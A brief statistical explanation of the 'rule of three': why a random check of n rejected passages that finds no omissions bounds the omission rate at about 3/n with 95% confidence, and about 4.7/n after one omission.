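The upper limit of 3/n, for a random check of n rejected passages that finds no omissions, follows from a short calculation. With an omission rate of q, the chance of finding none is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the check can't rule out with 95% confidence:

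(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the check finds one omission, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.
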